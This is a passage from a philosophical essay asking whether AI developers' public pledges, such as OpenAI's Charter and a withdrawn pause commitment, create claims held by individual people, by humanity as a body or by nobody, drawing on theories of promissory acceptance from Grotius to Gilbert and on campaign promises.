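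Wording also affects who holds a claim. On any of these theories, a bare mission statement gives nobody a claim, however badly people need the benefit. OpenAI's clause on helping a safer rival, unlike its sentence about fiduciary duty, names no one to whom the commitment is owed. To show that this clause gives the schoolteacher a claim, one would have to argue that OpenAI addressed the whole Charter to the public, and so to her.

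## Whether a promise must be heard and accepted

Suppose OpenAI did address its whole Charter to the public. The schoolteacher in Nairobi belongs to the public, but she has never read the Charter, and nobody has asked her whether she wants what it offers. Whether she is a promisee depends on whether a promisee must hear the promise or accept it.

Philosophers often treat four conditions as one, though some can hold without the others. Suppose a man leaves his sister a voicemail promising to look after her dog in August.

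- He addresses the promise to her. A colleague who overhears him learns about the promise, but he hasn't promised the colleague anything.
- His sister hears it. She plays the message and grasps that he is making a promise and not just thinking aloud. This is uptake in the narrow sense.
- She does not reject it. She would reject it if she rang back to say that she preferred a kennel.
- She accepts it, perhaps by texting "Yes please".

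If her phone falls into a lake before she plays the message, he has addressed a promise to her that she has neither heard nor rejected. Most people are in that position with AI developers' pledges. If she plays the message and forgets to reply, she has heard the promise without rejecting it, and people could disagree about whether she has accepted it.

A person can also be in the audience without being a promisee. Roth imagines a speaker who tells a meeting that he is promising Justin, one of those present, to send out some reports by the end of the week. Everyone there is being addressed and may believe him, but only Justin can release him from the promise. Investors, regulators and the public all read a developer's website, so the wording has to show which of them the developer is promising. The developer may not be able to excuse itself by saying it never meant the public to read the page,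 since *Knotty Promises, or How to Lose Friends and Alienate People* argues that people can do something very like promising without intending to communicate the promise to the listener.

There is also an old dispute about whether the promisee must hear the promise. Fisher, Francis and Townsend (2023), in *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake*, trace it to J. L. Austin, who studied the things people do by speaking, such as promising and warning.

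### How lawyers came to require acceptance

In ancient Rome, people made formal promises by question and answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the jurist Gaius: "Do you promise? I promise". The promisee spoke first, so he had already shown he wanted the promise. But Roman lawyers also enforced a few promises that nobody had asked for, including promises to pay a city.

In *Jesuit freedom of contract*, the legal historian Decock (2009) recounts how this rule about cities became important in a dispute among Catholic theologians around 1600. The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina relied on a common maxim that every legal obligation rests on a natural, or moral, one. Since the Romans had enforced promises to cities that the cities had not accepted, he concluded that unaccepted promises bind people morally. Leonardus Lessius, a Jesuit who taught in Leuven, could not easily deny the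 maxim, so he reinterpreted the Roman texts. In his view, they only stopped the donor from withdrawing the promise before the city could accept it, and the obligation was suspended until the city did. Lessius compared the promisor's will to a flame, which cannot heat a bowl of water until someone puts the bowl on the fire.

Lessius wanted to protect the promisor's freedom to change his mind. His fellow Jesuit Tomás Sánchez explained this freedom by comparing a promise to a law that someone makes for himself. A promisor can withdraw his promise until the other person accepts it, just as a sovereign can repeal his own laws. On Sánchez's view, acceptance removes the promisor's power to release himself, a power Hobbes thought no bound person could have.

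Lessius also denied, against Molina, that a promise could bind someone who had kept it to himself. Decock compares this with the rule that a sovereign must publish a law before it can bind anyone. The comparison suggests that a company must make a serious effort to tell people about its pledge before it can claim to have promised them anything. It doesn't show that all of them must have heard about the pledge, since a published law also binds people who have not read it.

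These writers disagreed about what a promise creates as well as when it binds. In *Freedom. The legacy of early modern scholasticism to contract law*, Decock contrasts Lessius with the Italian theologian Cajetan, who thought that people had to keep their promises only as a matter of honesty and truth. This is close to an undirected obligation. Lessius thought that an accepted promise gives the promisee a right over part of the promisor's liberty, so the promisor owes performance to the promisee.

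The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius adopted the requirement of acceptance in 1625, and his influence spread it across Europe. In *On Promises*, he distinguishes three ways of speaking about one's future conduct. A speaker may report what he now intends, in which case he only has to be sincere. He may show that he is resolved to stick to his plan, and then he has a duty to do so, though nobody has a right to hold him to it. Or he may show that he means to give another person a right. For a promise to convey a right, Grotius writes, acceptance is "no less necessary than in a transfer of property".

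So Grotius's requirement concerns the promisee's right, and he allows that people can have a duty to keep their word even when nobody has such a right. A developer that announced a firm resolution might have that kind of duty. But Grotius also thinks that someone who tries to give another person a right may blamelessly withdraw before that person accepts. The odd result is that a developer that merely declared itself resolved would be bound at once, while one that tried to give everyone a right could still back out.

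Grotius makes acceptance easier than it sounds in two ways. He treats an earlier request as acceptance, so a woman who has petitioned a company for outside tests does not need to write again when it promises them. And when a promise is a pure gift, he thinks the promisee can usually accept it without informing the promisor. The schoolteacher could therefore accept a pledge in Nairobi without contacting anyone in San Francisco, but she would have to do so before the pledge was withdrawn. On this view, Anthropic's February 2026 withdrawal of its commitment to pause was effective only against people who had not yet accepted the commitment.

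Not all lawyers followed Grotius in requiring acceptance. According to *Unilateral Promises*, Scots law and two European model codes recognise a general kind of promise that binds without acceptance, while most European legal systems recognise only limited categories of such promises.

### Gifts and unwelcome promises

Darwall defends the requirement of acceptance by comparing a promise to a gift. If a woman leaves a piano on her neighbour's doorstep, she has only offered it to him, and it becomes his when he takes it. The Jesuit Pedro de Oñate made a similar comparison in the seventeenth century. Decock reports that Oñate thought a promisor donates an obligation, which stands in for the promised thing until he delivers it.

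People should be able to refuse the gift of a piano partly because it takes up space. A claim takes up no space, so the comparison is convincing only if being a promisee can also be a burden. Roth argues that it can, because people sometimes don't want what someone has promised, or it has irritating consequences for them. Even a promisee who likes the promised act may not want it done for her. Suppose an admirer promises a woman that he will give his weekends to a charity she supports. She may be glad for the charity but not want to be involved with him. She would also have the power to release him, and some responsibility for using that power when she should. Roth concludes that people should have a say in whether they enter such relationships, and that being able to accept or refuse promises gives them one.

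He adds a practical argument, in which one of two old friends who live far apart promises to visit the other in May. The host would have liked him to come later in the summer. Since he can't, she prefers May to June, but only because he made the promise. The visitor cannot easily tell from her wishes whether he is now obligated to come, but if she says "Yes, come in May", that settles the question.

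A developer has this problem on an enormous scale, because it can't know what billions of people would like it to do. But it can't ask them all either. Roth's practical argument explains why acceptance is useful between friends, but it gives less reason to require acceptance where nobody could get it, particularly if the promise is to take a precaution that almost everyone would want.

### Gilbert's joint commitments

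The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks acceptance is part of what a promise is. If two people agree to go for a walk together, neither can properly call it off alone, because they share a single commitment. Gilbert thinks a promise has the same structure. X has promised Y something when the two are jointly committed to endorsing, as a body, a plan in which X does it. Each must have openly expressed readiness for this commitment, and this must be common knowledge between them, so that each knows that the other knows. Each party to a joint commitment owes it to the other to act accordingly, which would explain why promissory obligations are directed.

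Gilbert thinks the promisee takes on an obligation too. If Laura promises to telephone Sam, and he accepts but then leaves his phone off the hook, she can rebuke him.

A less welcome consequence of the account is that the promisee seems unable to cancel a promise alone, because both parties have a single commitment. Gilbert discusses Joe, who has promised to return Jane's book on Tuesday. Jane tells him to keep it, and he answers that he promised to return it and will. Gilbert thinks it is at best unclear whether Jane can insist that the promise is over. Her critics reply that Jane can't forbid Joe to bring the book back, but she can end his obligation to do so. They seem to be right. Gilbert has suggested that promisor and promisee could share an understanding that the promise lasts only as long as the promisee wants it to, but many people make promises without having thought about release.

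The critics also doubt that making a promise is something two people do together. They imagine a demon who announces that he will kill the next person to make a promise. Sam shouts, "I promise never to forget you, Laura!" If promising were a joint act, Laura would have made the promise too, yet it would be strange for the demon to kill her as well as Sam.

On Gilbert's account, a developer could promise something to the donor who questioned its founders over lunch, but hardly to the schoolteacher, because she has not expressed readiness for anything and there is no common knowledge between her and the company. The account also implies that a woman who accepted a developer's promise to build AGI for everyone's benefit would owe it to the developer not to prevent it from doing so, which might rule out campaigning against its next data centre. It is hard to believe that a company could protect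 itself from its critics in this way by making them a promise they happened to welcome.

### Reinach and promises that need no answer

Adolf Reinach, an early twentieth-century German philosopher, agreed that promises create claims but denied that they always need acceptance. He thought people use the word "acceptance" for four things.

- Inner assent. Sam hears Laura's promise and says yes to it in his own mind.
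- An unintended sign of that assent, such as nodding while reading a contract.
- Telling somebody about it. Sam can tell anyone that he assents, and can do so as often as he likes.
- An act of accepting, as when Sam says "I accept" to Laura. He can do this only with her or someone who represents her, and only once.

Philosophers who follow Reinach argue that an obligation between two people can't depend on what one of them privately thinks, and that a nod only reveals the thought. If Sam tells his friend Pam that he assents to Laura's promise, this changes nothing between him and Laura. His acceptance does matter if Laura has made her promise conditional on it, for example by saying that she will call only if he agrees. It is then a condition like any other, such as rain in a promise to walk the dog if it rains. Many promises have this condition unstated. Someone who promises to sell a house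 or look after a friend's children plainly means "if you want me to". But if Laura's promise is unconditional, Sam doesn't need to accept it for it to bind her.

In their example, Laura keeps missing her runs, so to motivate herself she tells her flatmate Sam, "I promise to go for a run at 5 pm." He goes on washing the dishes and says nothing. Later he arranges a 5 pm online meeting and needs her room for it. When he sees that she hasn't got ready, he can demand that she go, and can rebuke her if she stays. He could do neither if she had only told him her plans.

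In this example, Laura may have made a resolution and used Sam as a witness, in which case he can remind her of it but she doesn't owe him the run. Even if she does owe it to him, Sam heard her and had the chance to object. So the example supports at most the view that a promisee can stay silent, not that a promisee can be unaware of the promise. Reinach himself thought that a promise, like a command, has to be heard.

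Charles Fried, among others, held that people must at least be able to refuse a promise, since they may not want the supposed benefit. A promise of shares in a company, for example, might expose the promisee to the company's debts. Reinach's followers reply that she can protect herself by releasing the promisor. This works for the shares, but less well for the woman with the admirer, who would have to deal with him in order to release him. If she could have refused his promise, he would never have owed her anything.

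### Whether silence is enough

Thomson made acceptance part of giving one's word, so on her account an unaccepted promise is only an invitation. According to Roth, Shiffrin requires only that the promisee has not rejected the promise.

Roth has three doubts about this. A promisee who takes a long time to decide can't assume that the promise is still in force when she says yes, and would have to ask. Some promises are such improper overtures that they don't deserve a reply, and ignoring one should not create an obligation. And a person might receive too many promises to keep track of, as people do with emails, and so fail to reject some she didn't want.

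The last doubt applies directly to AI, where several companies publish long policies and revise them often. The schoolteacher could hardly read them all to find the promises she wants to reject. How much this matters depends on what was promised. If a company has promised outside tests, the promise does her no harm and may help her, even if she never reads it. If it has promised to transform her profession for her own good, she has more reason to complain that it took her silence for consent.

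Roth is not certain that acceptance is always necessary. He allows that a politician's promise to the electorate, an example from Shiffrin, might create an obligation even though nobody can practically accept it. But he suspects that the politician would not owe its fulfilment to the voters in the way one friend owes another a promised visit. This is close to Grotius's view that people can have a duty to keep their word without anyone having a right to it. If Roth's suspicion is correct, a developer that breaks a pledge to humanity may do wrong without wronging the people who never accepted it.

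Roth connects acceptance with directedness because of his account of what accepting is. He proposes that when someone accepts a promise, she intends that the promisor do what he has promised, and she communicates this to him. Just believing the promisor isn't enough, because an eavesdropper can do that. Intentions settle practical questions, and Roth thinks the promisee settles whether the promisor will act, since he has no obligation until she accepts. The proposal also explains why it is irrational to accept two promises that can't both be kept, since that would mean intending two things that can't both happen.

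Sharadin (2017), in *Two Problems for Accepting as Intending*, objects that people who intend something have a reason to help bring it about, whereas promisees often don't. Suppose Cyril promises to make Salah breakfast, and Salah accepts. If accepting means intending that Cyril make breakfast, Salah now has a reason to slice some bread, since that would make breakfast more likely. But he could fairly complain that Cyril promised to make it *for* him. Sharadin grants that if Cyril can't find the eggs, Salah has a reason to tell him where they are, but denies that accepting gives Salah a reason to do everything that would help. People often accept promises so that they can stop thinking about how to get something done. If a friend promises to drive someone to the airport, the traveller can pack without checking whether the car has petrol.

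Sharadin adds that Roth's view would give promisors a reason to make promises to as many people as possible. On this view, if Cyril is lazy, he should promise the other guests, Jack and Jess, that he will make Salah's breakfast, because if they accept, they will have reasons to help by heating the oven. Roth might reply that the promisee intends Cyril to manage without help. But then Salah would stop Cyril from keeping his promise by slicing the bread for him, which can't be right either.

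These objections are strong, and they seem stronger when applied to a pledge to humanity. On Roth's account, a developer that persuaded a billion people to accept its promise of safe AI would have given each of them a reason to help it succeed. But a citizen who welcomes the promise may well think that safety is the company's job. Acceptance may still be necessary, since Sharadin attacks only Roth's explanation of why it is.

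### Promises that arrive late

Liberto's claim that uptake can work retroactively rests on cases in which the obligation seems to begin before the promisee has done anything. In some, the promisee receives or accepts the promise late. In others, she can't respond for a time or at all. And sometimes the promisor makes a promise to whoever turns out to fit a description, so nobody is the promisee yet.

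Some promises seem to bind before the promisee has heard or accepted them. A woman writes to her brother, who is at sea, promising to keep his old room free until June. If she lets the room to a lodger while the letter is still on its way, she seems to have already broken a promise to him. A man promises his unconscious wife that he will bring up her son. In January, a headteacher promises to pay the university fees of whichever pupil comes top in the summer exams. Nobody knows who that will be, but the school is not free to spend the money on a new roof in March.

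Liberto concludes that the obligation does begin that early. Lessius's treatment of promises to cities suggests a more cautious view, on which the brother has no claim to the room until he reads the letter, but his sister may not withdraw the promise in the meantime. If she rents the room to someone else before the letter arrives, then on Liberto's view she has broken an obligation she already had to her brother, whereas on the cautious view she has only deprived him of the chance to acquire a claim. That would still be a wrong, and it's natural to think that she has wronged *him*.

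Backward reach needs a limit. It seems better to require only that the promisee be able to take up the promise if nobody interferes, rather than actually take it up at some point. If actual uptake were required, whether the sister wronged her brother on Monday would depend on whether the letter reached him on Friday, and she could avoid having wronged him by intercepting it. Under the weaker requirement, a developer that quietly deleted its pledge before most people had seen it would gain nothing by doing so.

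### People who have not accepted a pledge to humanity

The table applies the four conditions to four members of humanity, supposing that a developer has addressed its pledge to everyone.

| Person | Addressed | Heard | Not rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer who has never heard of the developer | Yes | No, but she could hear of it later | Yes, though she has had no chance to reject it | No, but she could accept later |
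| A one-year-old | Yes | Not for years | Yes, but he can't reject anything | Only through someone else, or when he is older |
| A woman who will be born in 2050 | Only as whoever will be alive then | No | Yes, but she doesn't exist yet | Not yet |
| A bus driver who has read the pledge and opposes the whole project | Yes | Yes | No, at least in part | No, at least in part |

The farmer has no claim if Gilbert or Thomson is right. Scanlon's Principle F also excludes her, for the different reason that she expects nothing. On Grotius's view, she can acquire a claim by accepting the promise before the developer withdraws it. If non-rejection is enough, she seems to have a claim already, but someone might object that not rejecting a promise counts only if she knows about the promise. Liberto's view gives her case firmer support, because it explains why her ignorance need not matter yet.

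The reasons for requiring acceptance also help to decide the farmer's case. Roth's reasons protect the promisee from unwanted relationships and favours. It would be perverse to use them against a farmer who would welcome outside tests, just to excuse a company that freely promised them. Only Sánchez's reason, the promisor's freedom to change its mind, favours the company, and a developer can keep that freedom by openly reserving it. If it instead tells the world that it is binding itself, it has little reason to complain when people who hear late hold it to its word. So for precautions that hardly anyone would refuse, it seems best to say that the developer may not withdraw just because someone hasn't heard of the promise yet, and that she can accept it when she does.

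Infants need different treatment when a pledge concerns the next few years. The one-year-old could accept a promise of shared wealth when he grows up, but a developer that promises to delay a dangerous model next spring will have kept or broken its word before he can read. Albrecht's idea that parents can accept the promises they make to their own small children is easier to apply when the promise comes from an outsider. If an aunt promises to pay for a baby's schooling, his mother can accept for him. She could likewise accept a developer's pledge for him, if she has heard of it. Her power to refuse for him is presumably narrower. If the pledge can only make her son safer, she would need a reason based on his interests rather than her own opinion of the company.

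Liberto's idea of a promise to whoever meets a description also fits people not yet born. The woman born in 2050 could be to a developer what the best pupil is to the headteacher. One large difference is that the school will have a best pupil whatever the headteacher does with the money, whereas a developer's conduct might affect whether there are any people in 2050. If the developer broke a safety pledge and this caused human extinction, she would never exist to have a claim. Future people would therefore have no claims in the disaster that most worries those who want such pledges, although people alive now could still hold claims of their own.

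The bus driver is the clearest case of someone who can prevent a promise from being made to her. If she tells a developer that she wants no part in its plan to build AGI for her benefit, the developer can't say that it owes it to her to build AGI. Even Reinach's followers would reach the same result, because they would count her reply as releasing the developer. Her refusal doesn't cancel anyone else's claim. It also doesn't permit the developer to endanger her, because the care it owed her before it pledged anything doesn't depend on her accepting a promise.

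The bus driver can also reject the promise to build AGI while accepting promises to test models, to stop in an emergency and to share the proceeds if the company goes ahead. Similarly, someone can oppose her neighbour's plan to dig a basement and still accept his promise to repair any cracks in her wall. Developers therefore have a reason to write each commitment separately. If a company offers safeguards only as part of a project some people reject, those people can't accept the safeguards without appearing to endorse the project.

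### Accepting on behalf of everyone

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties by finding one body to accept for everybody. Grotius distinguishes three arrangements that could apply.

The developer could make its promise to the body itself, for example by promising a foundation that it will give people in poor countries free access to its medical models. In Grotius's scheme, the foundation then acquires a right that it can pass on to the people who are to benefit. Until they have that right, the developer can't revoke the promise, but the foundation can release the developer from it. The schoolteacher, like Talya, has much to gain but no claim yet. The arrangement still has practical advantages, because a foundation with lawyers can notice a breach and complain about it.

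The developer could instead promise each person directly, with the body accepting as their representative. Grotius thinks this completes the promise if they have commissioned the body to accept for them, either specifically or through a general commission that covers it. An elected government arguably has a general commission. Kenya's government already concludes treaties and receives aid for its citizens, so it might accept a pledge for the schoolteacher without a special vote. A military junta has a weaker case, and a stateless person may have no government to accept for her. Parents can accept for a child because they are responsible for him and he can't decide for himself, but a government can't accept for competent adults just because asking them would be expensive.

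Grotius also lets someone without a commission accept for an absent promisee if the promisor agrees, but this acceptance has a weaker effect. It only holds the promise open until the promisee ratifies or declines it. The person who accepted can't release the promisor in the meantime, because he has no right of his own. Grotius says that a promisor who backed out during this period would act against his own good faith but would not violate anyone's perfect right. So the promisor would have an undirected obligation until the promisee ratified the promise.

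This last arrangement suits a charitable foundation or an international body that nobody has elected. It separates the power to accept a promise from the power to release the developer from it. Accepting a promise of outside tests on behalf of people who have never heard of them takes almost nothing from those people, whereas releasing the developer gives up something valuable. Governments also have their own interests. A finance minister who hopes that a developer will build in his country, or a general who wants its newest model, may be glad to excuse it from a promised delay. People could therefore reasonably let their government accept pledges for them but deny it the power to waive those pledges.

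If Gilbert is right that promisees take on obligations by accepting, the body would need firmer authority even to accept on people's behalf, because it would be binding them not to obstruct the developer. A foundation that the developer had created and staffed could not accept for them on any of these views, because the company would then be accepting its own promise. An independent foundation could at least publish what it had accepted, in the languages people speak, and tell them how to refuse.

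## Who the promisee is when a promise is made to everyone

A foundation that accepts a pledge on behalf of other people has to know which people those are. A developer that writes "we promise all of humanity that we will share the profits of AGI" could be doing any of four things.

- It could be promising each person separately. The schoolteacher in Nairobi then has her own promise, and each of her pupils has another.
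- It could be promising humanity as one body, as a donor might promise a university a new library.
- It could be promising whoever fits a description, such as everyone alive on the day AGI goes on sale. Liberto's unidentified promisees, like the pupil who will come top, are of this kind.
- It could be promising some people it is dealing with now, such as its staff, that it will do something for everyone.

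OpenAI's wording does not settle whether the promisee is humanity as a whole or each person. A duty "to humanity" sounds like a duty to one body. The company's commitment to use its influence "for the benefit of all" sounds more like a concern for each person, but it specifies only who should benefit, not to whom the promise is made.

### The promisee and the beneficiary

Roth (2020), in *Directed Duty, Practical Intimacy, and Legal Wronging*, imagines promising a man that he will pay the man's elderly parents a surprise visit. If Roth stays at home, he wrongs the son, who is mildly annoyed, and not the parents, who are sad, even though the purpose of the promise is to benefit them.

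If a developer promises its staff that it will benefit humanity, the schoolteacher is in the same position as the parents. The staff could even release the developer from its promise in return for shares.

Cornell, in *The Puzzle of the Beneficiary's Bargain*, describes a taxi driver who contracts with a woman to fetch her parents from the airport, and then separately contracts with the parents to do the same. Courts have split on whether the second contract is valid, since the driver was already bound to make the trip. Morally, though, the second promise seems to let the parents insist on the ride in their own right, and to prevent their daughter from canceling it without their consent. Likewise, a developer that has promised its donors to benefit humanity can still make that promise to humanity itself.

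The table applies the usual marks of a directed obligation to the four kinds of pledge.

| The developer promised | Who can demand performance | Who can release the developer | Whom a breach wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | Each person, for themselves | Each person, but only from what it owes them | Each person to whom it breaks its promise |
| Humanity as one body | Someone with authority to speak for humanity | Humanity, if it can decide | Humanity |
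| Whoever fits a description | Nobody in particular yet, and later whoever fits it | The same people, once they fit it | Whoever turns out to fit it |
| Some people now, about a benefit for everyone | Those people | Those people | Those people |

### Holdouts and sellouts

People with separate claims can waive only their own, like the forty passengers on the coach. Page, in *Sec 2082 Effect Of Several Interests*, part of an older American treatise on contracts, gives the example of a client who promised two lawyers "severally" that he would pay each of them $5,000 if he won his case. He dismissed one and kept the other. The dismissed lawyer could sue by himself, even if his colleague was content.

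Whether this is a problem for a pledge to humanity depends on what the developer promised. If it promised everyone $10 and all but one man waived the money, it could pay him his $10 and would owe the others nothing. But if it promised to hold back a model, any one person could keep it bound by refusing to waive the promise. If only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,300 people, and infants couldn't waive their claims at all, so in practice the developer could never get everyone to release it from the promise.

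The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* helps to explain why this is troubling. If just one citizen had a right that his nation govern itself, he would have a right over his compatriots' lives that they themselves lacked. A lone holdout would be in much the same position, deciding for eight billion people whether they could use the model. Her position is less objectionable because the others had the same right and chose to give it up, though they didn't choose to give it to her.

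Since claims can be outweighed, the developer might still be justified in releasing a model that would cure a common disease. It could also have avoided the difficulty by promising to hold the model back unless, say, two thirds of people in a fair worldwide vote wanted it released. If the vote passed, those who opposed release would no longer have a claim under the promise.

Lawyers can also treat several promisees jointly, as a unit entitled to the performance together (Williston, *Sec 317 Nature Of Joint Rights*). This creates the opposite danger, because a release by one joint promisee traditionally discharged the debt to them all (Page, *Sec 2081 Release By Joint Promisee*). A developer could then buy one person's signature and be free of its pledge to everybody else. Courts of equity, which softened the strict rules of the common law, could intervene if one promisee had colluded with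 the promisor to defraud the others.

The strict rule makes some sense for business partners, who choose each other and can settle accounts among themselves, but nobody chose to be in partnership with the rest of humanity. It would be absurd if a stranger in Ohio could waive what a developer owed the schoolteacher, so a joint claim held by everyone would need some procedure for deciding together whether to waive it.

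### Humanity as one body

Philosophers who discuss the rights of groups usually begin by asking what sort of group could have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter French's contrast between a mere collection, such as the people waiting at a bus stop, and an organisation with offices and rules for making decisions, such as the Red Cross. Christian List and Philip Pettit think a group can be an agent if it can form beliefs and desires, keep them reasonably consistent and act on them. Companies and churches can do this, but humanity can't, because it has no procedure for turning the opinions of billions of people into a collective decision. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are governments, and each has one vote in the General Assembly whether its population is as large as India's or as small as Tuvalu's.

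Adina Preda, who holds a will theory of rights, thinks that only groups with procedures for making collective decisions can have rights. Humanity has no such procedure, so on her view it can't have a right that a promise be kept. In *Rights and Demands*, Gilbert (2025) understands a duty to someone as equivalent to that person's standing to demand the act. If nobody can make a demand as humanity, a developer has no duty to humanity in her sense.

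Interest theorists allow more kinds of things to hold claims. Keith Graham points out that a group can flourish, or suffer injustice, without being an agent. Humanity might then have claims in the way an infant does. But an infant has parents who can complain on his behalf, and nobody has comparable authority over humanity's affairs. The claim would exist, but nobody could press it, waive it, or accept an apology for its breach.

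Philosophers also disagree about whether humanity can have obligations, for instance to end poverty. Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that large groups cannot have obligations if they are not agents. *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* argues that they can. It grants that people must be able to address a statement of obligation to some agent, but denies that this agent must be the one with the obligation. Even if Collins is right, humanity might still have claims, since infants have claims but no obligations. If the opposite view is right, one could argue similarly that individuals can voice a claim that belongs to humanity as a whole.

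The encyclopedia describes a less mysterious possibility, that a group's right is "their" right rather than "its" right. Suppose traffic makes a city dangerous to walk in. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too small to oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be enough. The pedestrians would then hold the right jointly, without having to organize. Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of such rights.

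Raz adds up people's interests because no single interest is strong enough to create the duty. This reasoning fits everyone's interest in safe AI better than it fits a promise, which can create a duty without combining interests. If the mayor promises one pedestrian a walkway, he owes it to her, even if it would be odd to build it for her sake. A developer could likewise promise a pause to a single person, so the size of the undertaking gives no reason to think that people hold the claim jointly. A joint claim would have to follow from what the developer said, and developers rarely say whether the claim is joint.

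The holders of a joint claim also change whenever the group's membership changes. The encyclopedia suggests that this hardly matters as long as the members' interests stay much the same. It matters more with promises, because the people alive in 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter, are not exactly the people alive now. A developer that wants to include people born later does better to address its promise to whoever is alive at the relevant time.

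### Ten dollars each

Suppose a developer announces that it will give humanity $83 billion, or $10 for each of 8.3 billion people. It then gives all the money to half of them, at $20 each, and nothing to the other 4.15 billion.

If the developer promised each person $10, it has wronged everyone it left out. It still owes them $41.5 billion, even though it has already spent the full amount. A man who owes two friends $10 each doesn't settle both debts by giving one of them $20. The people who received $20 have no complaint of their own, and they can't forgive the developer on behalf of those who got nothing.

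The answer changes if the developer promised each person that *everyone* would get $10. A man who received $20 could then complain that he had been promised an equal division. He might care about that, especially if his sister was left out. All 8.3 billion people would have a complaint, though the excluded half would have the more serious one.

If the developer promised $10 a head to humanity as one body, it has wronged humanity by dividing the money as it did, but a woman who got nothing can't claim $10 in her own name. If it promised only that humanity would receive $83 billion, it could argue that it kept its word, because human beings received all of it. *Group rights and shared interests* discusses the worry that a group's rights might override those of its members. Here, the developer could answer some people's complaints by pointing to its payments to others.

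Perhaps the developer promised $10 each to everyone alive on 1 January 2030. A man who died in December 2029 would have no claim, but a baby born that month and still alive on the date would. Once the date arrived, anyone then alive who wasn't paid could complain just as if the developer had promised them by name. But if it had promised $20 each to "half of humanity, whom we will choose", nobody outside the chosen half would have a claim.

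Finally, if it made the promise only to its staff, it has wronged all of them, including those who got $20. The other people it left out have missed out on $10, but it hasn't broken a promise to them.

Now suppose the pledge was only that the $83 billion would leave humanity better off overall. Half of humanity gained and nobody lost, so the developer kept the pledge, whoever the promisee was. Even if the developer made the pledge to the schoolteacher personally and she received nothing, it did what it promised her. It would have kept the pledge even if the project had also cost each person in the other half $5, because the gains would still have exceeded the losses by more than $62 billion. Those people might complain that the developer had harmed them, but not that it had broken the pledge.

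### A clear promisee and a vague promise

Most pledges to humanity are less definite than a pledge of $10 each and more demanding than a pledge of an overall benefit. Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, distinguishes two ways in which such an obligation can be indefinite. His example, taken from R. Jay Wallace, is a duty to give 10% of one's income to the people most in need. No needy person has a right to the whole 10%. Wallace's solution is that the giver owes it to each of them to do a fair share towards relieving the need, so each has a claim, but exactly what it requires is left open. Alternatively, the giver may owe a definite amount to some needy people whom he is free to choose, in which case no needy person can say in advance that the money is for her.

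On the first version, the schoolteacher could demand that a developer make a fair effort and perhaps explain what it had done, but she couldn't demand a particular service or sum. On the second version, she couldn't demand that it choose her.

Jonker argues that a vague duty can still match a right if both are described equally vaguely. A duty to do whatever secures people's participation in politics matches a right to whatever secures it. So the vagueness of "benefit all of humanity" would not stop each person from having a claim, but it does make the claim much less useful. Suppose a woman promises her nephew that she will do something nice for him one day. He is clearly the promisee, but he can't demand a bicycle, and each year she can say that she will do something later. She would plainly have broken her promise only if she renounced it or died without doing anything for him. Even then,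 it would be hard for him to say what would make up for it.

People often state rights in broad terms on purpose. Jonker notes that campaigners and drafters of bills of rights use words like "security" and usually leave the details to policymakers. Mission statements are just as broad, but the company that has the duty also works out the details.

A promise that humanity will benefit is also peculiar because it describes a result without specifying any action. In a Jotwell review of a 2025 book by Cornell, the legal scholar Sandy Steel discusses Cornell's example of a roofer who finishes a job and promises that the roof will last twenty years. The roof fails the next winter. Cornell thinks the roofer has wronged the customer and owes an apology as well as a new roof. But he doubts that the customer had a right before the roof failed, because the roofer had nothing more to do. Steel changes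 the example so that the work is excellent, such roofs have never been known to fail, and a hidden flaw in one timber ruins this one after ten years. Steel thinks this roofer should regret what happened but has not wronged anyone.

Steel's version seems right, and it suggests that a careful developer would not have wronged people if its technology disappointed them for reasons nobody could have detected. If Cornell is right, those people could complain, but only afterwards, which is little help if the pledge was meant to prevent a catastrophe. People who want a claim they can use before a catastrophe need a promise of particular precautions.

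### Election promises

The closest everyday case is a candidate's promise to voters. The candidate addresses thousands or millions of strangers, some of whom hope she will never do what she says. *Promises made promises kept* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) describes how winners later cite their campaign commitments as mandates for their policies.

Norris (2022), in *On the Ontology of Promises and Promissory Obligations*, argues that campaign promises are real promises and create real obligations. Voters treat them that way. In 1988 George H. W. Bush told the Republican convention, "Read my lips: no new taxes." Two years later he signed a bill that raised several taxes, and his opponents, including some in his own party, used the broken promise against him at the next election. Candidates also invite people to rely on them. If a candidate says that she intends to ban fracking, voters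 take her to have promised it, even though statements of intention are not normally promises.

Laboratory experiments by Corazzini, Kube and colleagues support part of this. Campaign promises influenced how people voted and what their representatives then did, which is evidence that people take such promises seriously, although it can't show to whom the representatives owed anything. *Read My Lips*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, applies contract law to an imaginary broken campaign promise and finds every element of a breach, but concludes that contract remedies suit such cases poorly.

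The political philosopher Eric Beerbohm is more doubtful. Because legislators act together, he thinks voters should take a candidate's promises as a sign of what a group of legislators intends to do. Norris replies that candidates present themselves as the person who will get the job done, and that one person can sometimes decide the outcome. A president can veto a bill alone, and Senator John McCain's vote helped defeat the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, 51 to 49.

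Hanford (2019), in *Campaign Promises*, raises an objection that bears more directly on pledges to humanity. The philosopher John Searle held that a speaker can promise something only if the hearer would prefer her to do it. She cannot promise a man that she will cut off his finger if he wants to keep it, though she can threaten to. A candidate who says she will close the coal mines may please most of her audience, but the miners hear a threat. Hanford concludes that campaign promises are a different kind of speech act from ordinary promises.

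The objection seems right about the miners, but the candidate may still have promised something to the people who want the mines closed. Similarly, when a developer says it will build AGI for everyone, a bus driver who opposes the whole project may take this as a threat even though her passengers take it as a promise.

Norris argues instead that the promisee is the electorate as a group, which accepts the promise by electing the candidate. Norris thinks voters can act together despite wanting different winners, because they share the aim of choosing a representative by a fair procedure. This explains how an electorate can choose a candidate, but it is less clear that choosing her means accepting everything she promised. Voters have to take a candidate's programme as a package, and many who vote for her dislike parts of it.

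If the electorate is the promisee, Norris can also explain how a politician stops being bound by a promise that the public no longer wants kept. Donald Trump promised in 2015 to build a wall on the Mexican border. Norris argues that when most voters turned out not to want it, the electorate had released him, and the supporters who still wanted it could not hold him to it because they were only part of the promisee. But a promisee can change their mind without releasing the promisor. If Jonker has promised to help Stephanie move and she secretly hopes he won't turn up, he still has to go until she tells him otherwise. Likewise, an opinion poll showing that voters no longer want a policy would not release a president from his promise to carry it out, though a referendum could.

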